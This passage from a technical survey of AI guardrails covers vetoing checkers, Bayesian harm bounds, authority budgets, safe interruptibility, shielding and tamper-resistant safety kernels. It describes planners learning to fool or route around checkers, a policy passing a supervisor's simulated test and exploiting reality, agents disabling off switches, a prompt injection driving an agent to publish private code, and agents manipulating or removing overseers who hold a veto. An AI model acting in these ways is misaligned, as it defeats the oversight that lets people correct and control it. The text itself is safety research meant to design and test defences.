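Some researchers object to running such a search at all. Turner (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, considers designs in which an *actor* looks for plans that a *grader* will rate highly. He compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about his mother's judgement that he is working hard. The second child gains whenever he fools her. Similarly, an actor that optimises for high ratings gains by finding plans that the grader overrates, however well the designers chose what the grader should measure. Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence.

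With a veto, the planner has less to gain from fooling the checker, because a plan only needs to pass. In the server example, fooling the checker gains the planner 3 points, the difference between C and A, and would gain it nothing if A scored 9. Adding the checker's risk estimate to the planner's score removes this advantage, because the planner then gains by lowering the estimate for every plan.

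One reader of Turner's post objected that unless planning proves unnecessary, or everyone agrees to avoid it, somebody will have to work out how to get its benefits safely. Another noted that charitable funders also judge proposals written to win their approval, and respond by making their evaluation more robust. Turner replied that a funder cannot avoid such applicants, whereas somebody designing a system from scratch can leave them out. He admitted he had no way to capture the benefits of search without its risks, but argued that a realistic agent considers perhaps three plans and steers away from those that would exploit its own judgement.

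Considering fewer plans helps, since the best of three benefits from much less luck than the best of 100. But the number of plans considered can be misleading, because if the planner's training has already selected for plans that pass, those three are the result of a much larger search.

### Whether the search should run at all

Turner draws on a rule that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed for advanced AI. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states that an AI should be designed so that it and its human operators never come into conflict. If designers want to keep an AI off the internet, they should first ask how to build one that wouldn't use the internet even if it had access. An air gap should be a backup, just as engineers build a containment shell around a nuclear reactor without planning for the core to melt.

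The argument is that an AI looking for a way out is still running a search against its operators, even if it finds none. The operators must have thought of everything the search might consider, and they can never be confident that they have. On this view, an attempted escape should surprise them and lead them to look for the assumption that failed. By the same standard, a block on a seriously harmful plan would be a reason to stop and investigate the planner.

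Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three approaches. For the server agent, *directing* means the agent wants the company to keep its records. *Limiting* means it doesn't plan about invoices at all, for example because it searches only an approved list of temporary folders. *Opposing* means it looks for ways to remove the invoices and a safeguard stops it. A veto on finished plans is opposition, so it should be a backup to the other two. A shield that gives the planner a menu of safe actions before it chooses is closer to limiting, as long as the planner doesn't look beyond the menu.

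Arbital calls implementing this principle a major open problem. If designers make an AI want its shutdown button to exist, it may still want nobody to press the button. If they also make it want the button pressed whenever people want to press it, it may try to influence what people want. It is also hard to build an AI that never thinks about the button, because an accurate model of its surroundings includes the button.

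Defenders of the veto argue that planners already write code and operate computers, and nobody can show that a given planner runs no harmful search. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would prefer that developers stop building general-purpose agents, but recommend trustworthy guardrails if they continue. Arbital also accepts blocking as a second line of defence, so the two sides disagree mainly about deployment. An operator who cannot show that a planner runs no harmful search can either leave it switched off or rely on the veto. Relying on the veto is easier to defend when the planner's worst undetected plan would lose some invoices than when it would cause widespread, irreversible harm.

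### A predictor without goals

A checker with goals of its own might misreport a plan's risk to serve them. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the checker to be *non-agentic*, meaning that it predicts events without trying to bring any about. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, has a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities.

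Several features are meant to keep the system from having goals. Training uses a fixed dataset and does not reward the system for affecting the outside world. The system keeps no memory between queries, and operators can ask for the probability of an event on the assumption that nobody will see the answer, which removes the incentive to make predictions come true. Shorter theories also start with a higher probability, so a theory that needs 10 extra bits to encode a hidden agenda starts out 1,024 times less probable than one without it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that agency might still emerge and that the question needs more research.

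*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The paper also recommends adding controls that are partly independent of the predictor.

The mathematics comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. They compare the guardrail to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is true. An average of the members' risk estimates could hide a warning from the one who is right. The highest estimate on the committee can never be lower than the true risk, but a single implausible theory could then block everything. The guardrail therefore takes the highest estimate among the plausible theories:

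1. Rank the theories by their probability given the data so far.
2. Keep each theory that holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it.
3. Find the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory assigns to the proposed action.
4. Block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold *C*.

Take an invented case with four theories and a threshold of 5 per cent:

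| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 9% | 20% |
| 4 | 1% | 90% |

The weighted average is 2.8 per cent, so a guardrail that used it would pass the action. With α at 0.05, the cautious guardrail drops only theory 4, estimates 20 per cent and blocks the action. Raising α to 0.2 also removes theory 3, which lowers the estimate to 0.2 per cent, and the action passes.

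Let *P*(τ*) be the probability that the guardrail gave to the true theory τ* before it saw any data. If α is smaller than δ · *P*(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ:

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm among the theories kept

As long as the true theory stays in the set, the cautious estimate is never lower than the true risk, at all times and for every possible action at once. The planner can therefore examine a million plans without finding one that is riskier than estimated, so the optimizer's curse does not arise.

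The guarantee assumes that the true theory is among those considered, that harm is defined, and that the guardrail computes all the probabilities exactly. The data may depend on earlier actions. A second result assumes independent observations from a fixed source, and uses the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. With enough data, this theory's estimate is at least the true risk, but the theorem doesn't give the amount needed.

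Meeting the first assumption requires a very small α. If the true theory starts with a probability of one in 1,000 and the designer accepts a 5 per cent chance that the bound fails, α must be below 0.00005. The guardrail then has to take very improbable theories into account. In a realistic model of the world, the true theory would start with a far lower probability, so α would be smaller still, and some theory in the set would probably predict harm from almost any action.

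The third assumption leaves the planner a way to gain by searching. A real guardrail would approximate the probabilities with a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues list ensuring that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in it as an open problem. The bound rules out only a gap between the cautious estimate and the truth, so the planner can still exploit a gap between the network's output and the cautious estimate.

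The threshold also applies to single actions. If each of 25 actions carries an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 per cent. A correct bound on each action can therefore still allow a plan that is very likely to cause harm, unless the designer also limits the total risk.

### Tests of predictive guardrails

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a small simulated game. An agent chooses among 10 actions for up to 25 rounds and learns which ones give the highest rewards, but a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game, so the agent's goal conflicts directly with safety. They ran 10,000 games for each setting. A very small α prevented most explosions by blocking almost every action, so the agent received little reward. An α near 1 blocked few actions and led to frequent explosions. At intermediate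 values, the cautious guardrail performed about as well as one that used the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

The game was small enough to enumerate 1,024 possible reward patterns, and the agent sought reward but did not search for errors in the guardrail. The experiment therefore tests the trade-off between caution and usefulness, and provides little evidence about a planner that searches for loopholes.

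A later version, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) by a team led by Yoshua Bengio, changes the blocking rule. The guardrail withholds an output if giving it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by at least a set amount. An increase in risk from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent raises the log-odds by about 0.69, so a limit of 0.5 would block the output. The theorems put an upper bound on the probability that training produces a predictor that, even with the guardrail, raises the log-odds of harm beyond a system-wide limit. LawZero, the nonprofit that released the paper, presents this as a formal safety case in its statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), but experiments would still have to show that a real network meets the theorems' conditions.

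If the checker compares an action with abstention, the planner can again influence the verdict by making abstention riskier. Suppose freezing in the road carries a 50 per cent risk of a collision and dashing for the kerb carries 40 per cent. The dash lowers the log-odds of a collision and passes, even if the planner put the robot in the road. The paper notes that situations in which abstention is risky need a separate analysis and a conservative default action.

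*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examines a related design in which a predictor gives its forecast to a language-model agent as advice. In one case, an agent was handling an appeal to restore a video. The predictor gave the agent's proposed action a risk score of zero but still advised it to generate a safer one. The agent took the zero as proof that it had met all the procedural conditions and carried out the original action. A bare "pass" would have given it less to misread. One case can't show how common this is, but it illustrates how an agent can read more into a favourable score than the predictor assessed.

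### Showing the planner what authority costs

Each of these guardrails has to recognise a harmful plan. Parkinson and colleagues propose a mechanism that can discourage some harmful plans without recognising them, by charging for the access they need. A coding assistant with a broad GitHub token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. The assistant doesn't distinguish these 16 from the read-only tools, so nothing steers it towards a read-only one. In a study Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 language-model agents chose a tool with more power than necessary in over 30 per cent of scenarios.

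Under *elastic least privilege*, an agent starts with a small baseline of authority and leases more when it needs it, up to limits set by its owner. It pays from a budget that refills over time, at a rate of:

cost per minute = stiffness × sum of (hardening × power) over all leases

Power might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Stiffness rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as holding private data and a public channel after reading untrusted text. Hardening rises with every recent request, including refused ones, so repeated attempts use more of the agent's budget, which all its copies and sub-agents share. A separate component issues and withdraws the credentials, and it refuses the forbidden combination however much of the budget is left.

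A penalty for authority could stop the server agent from choosing C even though the checker would pass it. Suppose the designers subtract points from a plan's score for the authority it uses, with 4 points subtracted for write access to the invoice archive. C then scores 4 and A still scores 5, so the agent chooses A. A penalty of 2 would be too low, because C would score 6 and the agent would still choose it. The penalty also has to enter the planner's objective somehow, since Parkinson and colleagues point out that a planner has no inherent reason to save its budget.

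They illustrate the scheme with a simulation that uses parameters they chose. In one task, an agent repairs a failing software build. It leases read access first, adds write access for six minutes and returns both, at a cost of 93 units. Leasing both for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240. In another task, a malicious instruction hidden in a public issue tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent leases eight private repositories, while the cost rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute. It can't afford a ninth, and the owner receives one request covering 22 repositories instead of 22 separate prompts. The fixed ban on the forbidden combination stops the agent from publishing anything.

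The enforced limits hold even if the planner ignores the prices, as long as the agent can reach the resources only through the component that issues credentials. The budget caps how much extra authority the agent holds and for how long. But a few seconds may be enough to leak a secret, so the most dangerous permissions must still be banned or require approval for each use.

Whether planners respond to visible prices is an open question. Parkinson and colleagues propose comparing agents that see no prices, agents told to use little authority, agents that see prices but have no budget, and agents that see prices and have an enforced budget. Visible prices could also help an attacker, because a high price reveals which repositories hold sensitive data. Showing only broad price bands would hide some of this information but make it harder for an honest planner to find the lowest-priced safe route.

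## Training a planner whose actions can be blocked

A planner with fixed weights reacts to prices and refusals only within a task. If it keeps training after the checker enters service, each block also affects what it proposes in future. Suppose the checker keeps stopping the delivery robot at one busy junction. The robot could learn to respect the block and stop proposing to cross in front of cars, or to ignore the block and keep proposing the same thing. It could also learn to avoid the checker by taking a street where blocks are rare, or to influence the checker by waiting behind the parked lorry that hides cars from the radar. What the robot learns depends largely on how the training algorithm credits an action that the robot chose but did not carry out.

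### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for fetching one from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the shutdowns changed the task it was learning.

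Their first step is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings:

executed policy = θ*I*(*s*) · interruption policy + (1 − θ*I*(*s*)) · learner's own policy

*I*(*s*) is the designer's rule for when to interrupt the learner in state *s*, and θ caps the probability that an interruption takes effect. When one does, the learner follows an interruption policy, such as "stop" or "step back from the kerb". The learner's own policy is *safely interruptible* if, for any such rule and any interruption policy, θ can rise to 1 over time while the learner's own policy still converges on the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

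Q-learning, a standard algorithm, meets this definition, and its close relative Sarsa does not. Both keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the discounted future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the estimate part of the way towards a target, which combines the reward *r* just received with the estimated value of the next state *s*′:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ · (the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) of any action *a*′)
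- Sarsa: *r* + γ · *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the system actually took next

Orseau and Armstrong show the effect of this difference in a world with two states and a discount factor γ of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 0.9 or move on and earn 1. In the second state, it can earn another 1, but an interruption forces an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, always earning 1 is worth 2, and staying forever is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving on is worth less than 1.75, so staying is the better choice.

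Sarsa's target uses the forced action, so Sarsa learns the lower value and stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning's target uses the best available action, even if the system did something else. Q-learning therefore still values moving on at 2 and returns to the second state however often people interrupt it there. It can do this because it is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn the value of one policy while the system follows another. *Safe-Sarsa* corrects Sarsa by drawing the next action in the target from the learner's own policy, whether or not the system executed that action.

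The proof requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, so θ cannot approach 1 too quickly. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *t* counts the steps. With *c* at 1, about one interruption in 14 still has no effect after a million steps. A smaller *c* makes these lapses rarer but slows learning about the states where they happen. A designer could tolerate the lapses in a robot that only gets wet, but would have to confine them to a simulator for one that crosses in front of cars.

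Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward for the task is correct. Under that assumption, a robot that ignores interruptions keeps doing its job. With a flawed proxy reward, the same robot keeps proposing a harmful plan because it scores best, and only the checker prevents the harm.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" extends the result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. With slight changes, this agent is safely interruptible in a weaker sense, on average over time. No computer could run it, but it is a counterexample to the claim that every sufficiently intelligent reward-seeker must resist shutdown. The paper leaves open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible.

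### When the executed action is not the chosen one

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes interruptions, vetoes and mechanical faults with one model. It extends the Markov decision process with a function *P*ᴀ(*a* | π, *s*), the probability that the system executes action *a* in state *s* when the planner's policy is π. The paper calls the result a *modified-action Markov decision process*.

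A ban sets this probability to zero for the forbidden action and rescales the rest. If the robot's policy is to cross at once 50 per cent of the time, wait 30 per cent and take a detour 20 per cent, a ban on crossing at once makes it wait 60 per cent of the time and take the detour 40 per cent. Because *P*ᴀ can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who tests the planner in simulation before letting it act, or who inspects a neural network's internal activity.

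Training methods that agree in an ordinary decision process come apart in this one:

- Evolution strategies try random variations of a policy and favour those that earn more. Like any method that directly maximises total reward, they adapt fully to the modification.
- Q-learning converges on the policy that would be best without any modification. So does *virtual Sarsa*, which uses the same target as Safe-Sarsa.
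- *Empirical Sarsa*, whose target uses the executed action, takes account of modifications at later steps but not at the current one. In some environments it has no stable solution.

Earlier gridworld experiments suggested that off-policy methods ignore interventions and on-policy methods adapt to them. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but ignores them, so the difference must come from the objective the algorithm converges to. By the same reasoning, the policy-gradient methods used to train language models also adapt to interventions if they credit each proposal with the reward that follows the check.

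Langlois and Everitt tested the methods in a small environment with a flawed reward. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with an abort, which loses the agent 3 points.

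Each method reached the same policy in all of its 100 training runs. The values in the last column follow from the environment's rules, and the bottom row shows an honest policy for comparison.

| Method | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
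| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Empirical Sarsa avoids the place where the supervisor intervenes. Evolution strategies find a policy that passes the supervisor's test and then exploits the flawed reward in reality. This can happen without a model of the supervisor or any intention to deceive, because the search selects for higher reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low scores, because the supervisor can see from their repeated attempts that the reward is wrong. This advantage depends on someone investigating the aborts and the supervisor catching nearly all the attempts.

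Two gridworlds from the earlier experiments showed that ignoring interventions has a downside. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. All four methods treat the supervisor and the whisky alike, as things that change the executed action, so a method that accounts for one also accounts for the other.

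A designer can separate the two cases by choosing what the training log records. A Q-learner treats a modification as part of the world if the log records the actions it chose, but not if the log records the actions that were executed. For the delivery robot, the log could record the action that the executor carried out after a veto, but the commanded direction when a bent axle makes the robot swerve. The robot would then learn to allow for the axle but not for the checker. This works only if the modification depends only on the chosen action, not on the rest of the policy as it does in the supervisor's simulation.

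### Whether to penalise a blocked action

The designer also has to decide what value to record in the training log for a blocked proposal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the two placements of a shield that later work has followed. A *preemptive* shield is the pre-shielding described earlier. The learner picks from a list of safe actions, so there are no blocked proposals to score. A *post-posed* shield sits after the learner and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The learner receives the reward for the executed action, so the action it proposed still needs a value.

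Suppose the robot proposes to cross and the shield makes it wait. There are at least three ways to record this:

| Record for "cross" | What the robot learns | Likely behaviour without the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Its starting estimate for "cross" never changes | Depends on that estimate |
| The same reward as "wait" | Crossing is as good as waiting | Often crosses |
| A penalty | Crossing is worse than waiting | Waits in situations like those where it was penalised |

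Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to remain active after training under both the second and third options. With a shared reward, the learner never has to distinguish unsafe actions from safe ones. With a penalty, it usually learns to avoid unsafe actions, but the final policy isn't guaranteed to be free of them.

Penalizing the planner for blocked actions gave worse results in one experiment. A robot in a 15-by-9 grid had to visit two regions without hitting the walls or another moving agent. In some versions, it submitted a ranked list of three actions and the shield executed the first safe one, while in others it proposed a single action. Only the version with a ranked list and no penalty found the best route, and the others settled on worse ones.

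That shield used an exact model of the grid, so every penalized move was unsafe. Most checkers also raise false alarms. These made up about two thirds of the blocks under the 9-second rule, so if every block were penalized, most penalties would be for harmless crossings. The robot would learn to avoid junctions where the checker is over-cautious as well as those where crossing is dangerous.

In their other tests, shielding prevented every violation without reducing performance. A simulated car without a shield still hit walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never did and learned faster. In a submarine video game, the shield did not change the score. In a water-tank task, the shielded learners found the best policy much sooner. Shielded learners probably learn faster because they cannot make fatal mistakes and so spend more of their training on useful actions.

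Training still converges behind a shield because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process. This argument holds only if the learner can observe any part of the shield's internal state that affects which actions it blocks. For example, if the shield forbids crossing the same road twice within a minute, a robot that cannot see the timer cannot learn why the same crossing is allowed at one moment and blocked at the next. The way the shield chooses substitute actions must also stay constant over time.

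### Taking the shield away

Some researchers treat a shield as something that can be removed after training. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), which builds shields for agents that may misclassify what they see, notes that a designer may discard the shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy, although keeping it is useful if the policy has no safety guarantee of its own. *CBF-RL* (2025) aims to remove the shield. During training, it filters the robot's actions and adds a reward term that favours safe ones. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter at run time.

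Removing a filter without such preparation can make a planner unsafe. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots to reach their goals in a shared space while a central filter corrected any command that would lead to a collision. Robots trained with soft actor-critic, a common algorithm, collided in 98 per cent of episodes once the filter was removed.

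Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons. The first is *action aliasing*. If a robot commands full speed towards a wall and the filter turns this into a stop, the log records the same harmless outcome as if the robot had commanded the stop itself. The algorithm then overvalues the dangerous command, much as in the shared-reward row of the table. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that the part of the algorithm that estimates values should learn from executed actions. The second reason is that the filter kept the robots from ever coming close to a collision in training, so they had no examples of how to get out of one.

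Their remedy for both problems is to have the robots learn only from executed actions and also learn to imitate the filter in artificial situations where they are about to collide. In simulation, robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. Robots that observed the whole scene collided in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes in the most crowded setting. Policies trained by the CBF-RL method collided in up to 44 per cent of episodes with local sensing, but that method was designed for single robots, and with one robot its collision rate was never above 4 per cent.

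Gadipudi and colleagues also prove how much imitation error the robots can afford. The filter lets a robot's safety margin *h* shrink at a rate of at most *kh*, as in the earlier braking example. If the imitating robot exceeds that rate by at most ν, then for robots that control their velocity directly:

*h* ≥ −ν/*k*

With *k* at 2 per second and a built-in buffer of 5 centimetres, a robot can close the gap almost 10 centimetres per second too fast without ever colliding, so small errors do not accumulate. This margin can be turned into a collision probability only if the artificial situations cover those the robots later meet. A team of twenty could use the policy from a team of three unchanged, but the robots avoided all collisions only in teams of up to eight.

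There are good practical reasons to remove a filter. For twenty robots, the central calculation took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between commands, and it needed every robot's position. But training the planner to imitate the filter puts the rule back into the planner's weights, where later training for speed could erode it. If a designer worries that the planner will search for ways around its rules, removing the filter gives up the veto's main advantage.

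Others keep the filter permanently and train the planner to work with it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a planner trained through a filter can reach the same performance in the long run as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. It also cites studies in which a planner unaware of its filter kept attempting unsafe actions. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, the robots compete using the same filter they trained with, and learn tactics that rarely trigger it. *FAITH* (2026) also leaves safety out of the task reward and lets the planner adapt to the interventions. Its filter is a trained network that only approximates the ideal one, so the theorem about the ideal filter does not guarantee that the deployed robot is safe.

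The optimality result is compatible with the 98 per cent collision rate because it applies to the planner and filter together, while the collision rate is for the planner alone. The pair can perform perfectly even if the planner proposes a dangerous action at every step. Those proposals matter even if nobody intends to remove the checker, because the checker can fail. In the earlier example of a checker that fails open, 5 per cent of the robot's proposals were harmful, and a harmful one went through unchecked about every 100 days. If training behind the checker raises that share to 50 per cent, one goes through about every 10 days.

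### Paths through the verdict

A *causal influence diagram* shows where a learner could gain by influencing its checker. It is a chart of what affects what, with special nodes for the decision and for the reward the decision is meant to maximise. For a planner with a checker, the main path is:

proposal → evidence → verdict → executed action → reward

The planner has an incentive to influence the checker's verdict if something the planner controls affects the verdict and the verdict in turn affects the planner's reward. Penalizing the planner for blocked actions adds a direct effect of the verdict on the reward.

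Langlois and Everitt distinguish two forms of this incentive. A planner with an *adversarial policy incentive* gains by changing its current choice or its structure, for example by choosing a plan that looks harmless or by appearing cooperative in a simulation. A planner with an *adversarial state incentive* gains by steering the world towards states where the checker interferes less, for example by stopping behind the lorry. Evolution strategies have both incentives, empirical Sarsa has only the second, and Q-learning has neither.

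In the real world, the checker's verdict still affects the reward a Q-learning planner receives. The diagram omits that path because it shows what the algorithm optimises, and Q-learning computes its estimates as if the system would execute every later choice. The proof covers Q-learning that stores its estimates in a table and explores without limit, so it is weaker evidence about large neural networks.

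When a path does exist, training on a monitor's verdict can produce misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained action filter.

Each remedy cuts one of the arrows, and each has a cost:

| Remedy | Arrow it cuts | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Take readings from sources the planner cannot affect | Proposal → evidence, apart from the proposal itself | Context that only the planner has |
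| Train as if the system executed every choice | Verdict → executed action, in the learner's estimates | The planner keeps proposing plans that the checker blocks |
| Do not penalise blocks | The shortcut from verdict to reward | A direct lesson about which plans are unsafe |
| Pay the planner what the blocked plan would have earned | Every route from verdict to reward | Any reason to prefer a plan that passes |
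| Stop training before the checker enters service | Reward → later versions of the planner | Adaptation to new conditions |

The fourth remedy builds on Armstrong's idea, described by Orseau and Armstrong, of using compensating rewards to cancel the effect of an interruption. For the server agent in the last section, deleting the invoices scored 9 and deleting temporary files scored 5. If the agent receives 9 points whether or not the checker blocks the invoice deletion, it gains nothing by disguising the plan, but it also has no reason to switch to the temporary files. It therefore proposes to delete the invoices every time and frees no space.

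As the discussion of Kunnas's essay showed, omitting the penalty leaves the longer path intact, and a frozen planner can still respond to verdicts within a task. No remedy can completely remove the arrow from the proposal to the verdict, because checking a proposal means basing the verdict on it. The designer can only make the verdict depend on the plan's real effects, so that the planner has to change those effects to change the verdict.

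A diagram also does not show how strong an incentive is. The server agent's path through the verdict is the same whether a disguised plan would gain it 3 points or nothing.

### Tolerating a safety measure

According to Arbital's *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, a corollary of Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle is that the first question about any proposed safety measure should be how to keep it from setting the AI against its programmers. For an off switch, designers should ask how to build an agent that does not mind when someone presses it. Before reinforcing the walls of a sealed box, they should try to build an agent that cares only about what is inside.

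An agent could go beyond tolerating a safety measure and want it to work. If its off switch broke, it would report the damage or repair the switch. Arbital describes this as a riskier aim, because the agent might substitute its own idea of what the switch should do. Similarly, an agent that wanted to stay in its box might build a second AI outside to keep it there. Many safety measures take effect only after something else has gone wrong, possibly unnoticed, and an agent with a hidden fault could do more damage by trying to make the measure work than by leaving it alone.

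Safe interruptibility is a limited form of this tolerance. The Q-learner doesn't resist interruptions, because its estimates don't favor resisting. But Yudkowsky points out that indifference is not enough for an agent that changes its own code or builds other agents. If the agent is indifferent to a safety measure in its code, it will tend to leave that measure out of the next version. A coding agent that rewrites the delivery robot's software to run faster might drop the call to the checker simply because the call takes time.

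Yudkowsky concludes that such an agent needs some positive motive to preserve the measure. A checker can be protected more simply, by keeping it outside anything the planner can rewrite, as OpenSSH keeps its monitor in a separate process. The new software can then control the wheels only through the checker, whether or not its author cared about safety. This protects the checker only on that robot, so if the planner can build and deploy a second one, complete mediation has to cover that action too.

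### A human veto as a cost

Yudkowsky asks for tolerance, and Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that many capable agents will lack it by default. The preprint concerns a human power to revoke an agent's goal or switch it off. Let *X* be how fully the agent expects to achieve its goal if nobody uses this power, *v* the probability that somebody does, and *L* the average loss if they do:

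expected achievement = *X* − *vL*

With *X* at 100, *v* at 10 per cent and *L* at 60, the veto lowers the agent's score by 6 points on average. Reducing *v* to 2 per cent recovers 4.8 of those points, so the agent gains from any way of doing this that loses it fewer than 4.8 points. This incentive doesn't depend on the agent's goal or require hostility towards people. The expected loss is larger on long tasks, since an independent 1 per cent chance of a veto each day gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one veto over 100 days.

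The formula does not determine how the agent responds to the loss. Clark lists four possible responses: complying, becoming indispensable, influencing the people who hold the veto, or removing them. The agent chooses by comparing what it would give up for each, and it complies when every way of reducing *v* would lose more than it recovers.

Clark describes the central claim as nearly analytic once its conditions are stated, so the conditions deserve most of the attention. The agent must hold its goal as *settled*, meaning it sees no corrective value in a veto. An agent that is unsure of its goal can learn from a veto what people want, and may prefer to defer. Even an agent that is sure of its goal may value vetoes if it expects to make mistakes. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of an error that would lose it 80 points, its overseers would catch half of such errors, and their unwanted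 vetoes would lose it 6 points on average. Their corrections would save it 8 points on average, so it is better off with the veto in place.

The argument also does not cover agents with incomplete preferences, because no single score represents what they want. Clark notes that a leading proposal for agents that accept shutdown, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, deliberately gives them such preferences. The argument also excludes goals that the agent can hand over to an irreversible process, because the agent then no longer needs to keep running to achieve them.

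Goals that depend on human welfare are a partial exception. An agent with such a goal cannot achieve it by killing the people whose welfare it serves, but it may still gain by manipulating the few who hold the veto. If the goal adds up the welfare of a million people and 100 of them are overseers, reducing the overseers' welfare to zero lowers the total by only about 0.01 per cent, assuming equal shares. The loss is much larger if the goal counts everyone's loss of control over the agent as a harm, and a goal that treats each person's autonomy as a constraint rules out manipulation entirely.

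Clark acknowledges that people dispute how many real systems have settled goals. The condition that an agent expects no useful correction is especially hard to meet, because current planners make many errors that a checker could catch. Orseau and Armstrong's Q-learner avoids the argument for a different reason, which is that its estimates leave out *v*. A planner that predicts vetoes accurately and maximises what it will actually achieve lacks this protection. Plain reward maximisation can produce the same behaviour without any explicit prediction, as it did in the simulation test when evolution strategies were used to find a policy.

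For a checker that blocks single plans, *L* is the difference in score between the blocked plan and the best plan that passes. Designers can reduce *L* without weakening any rule by adding permitted options. Suppose the checker blocks the server agent from deleting the invoices, and the only permitted option is deleting temporary files. Adding the safe way to free 8.5 gigabytes then reduces *L* from 4 points to half a point.

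## Testing whether the separation holds

Training affects what a planner proposes, but the designer still has to test whether the finished system stops the proposals it should. Testing works best when the designer first proves what can be proved, then attacks the boundary between planner and checker as if the planner were already hostile, then counts false alarms on ordinary work, and finally monitors the system in use.

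Two systems published in 2026 went through parts of this sequence. Their own authors tested both.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a personal AI agent split into two processes. One runs the planning language model and cannot open files, run commands or contact anything except the model's provider and the other process. The other process can do all of these things but does no planning. Its checker has up to four stages: fixed rules, pattern matching alongside a trained classifier, a second language model, and a person. An error at any stage blocks the action.

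Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, present a checker for AI systems that might tamper with their own controls. They require four properties:

- The checker runs in a separate process that the planner cannot change.
- It sits on the only path to any consequential action, so the planner cannot choose to skip it.
- If the checker fails, actions stop, and the planner does not start without it.
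- Every approval leaves a signed entry in a log that outsiders can verify, using a key that the checker does not hold.

The first two properties come from the reference monitor, and the third is failing closed. The fourth deals with a checker that an intruder has corrupted to approve everything. An outsider can work out from the policy what each decision should have been and compare it with the log.

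### What the proof covers

Dobrin and Chmiel prove the third property in two ways. The first uses a theorem prover on a simplified model of the system, and shows that every state of the model satisfies this rule:

(the gate opens) and (the system is set to fail closed) ⇒ (the kernel answered "allow") and (the connection did not fail)

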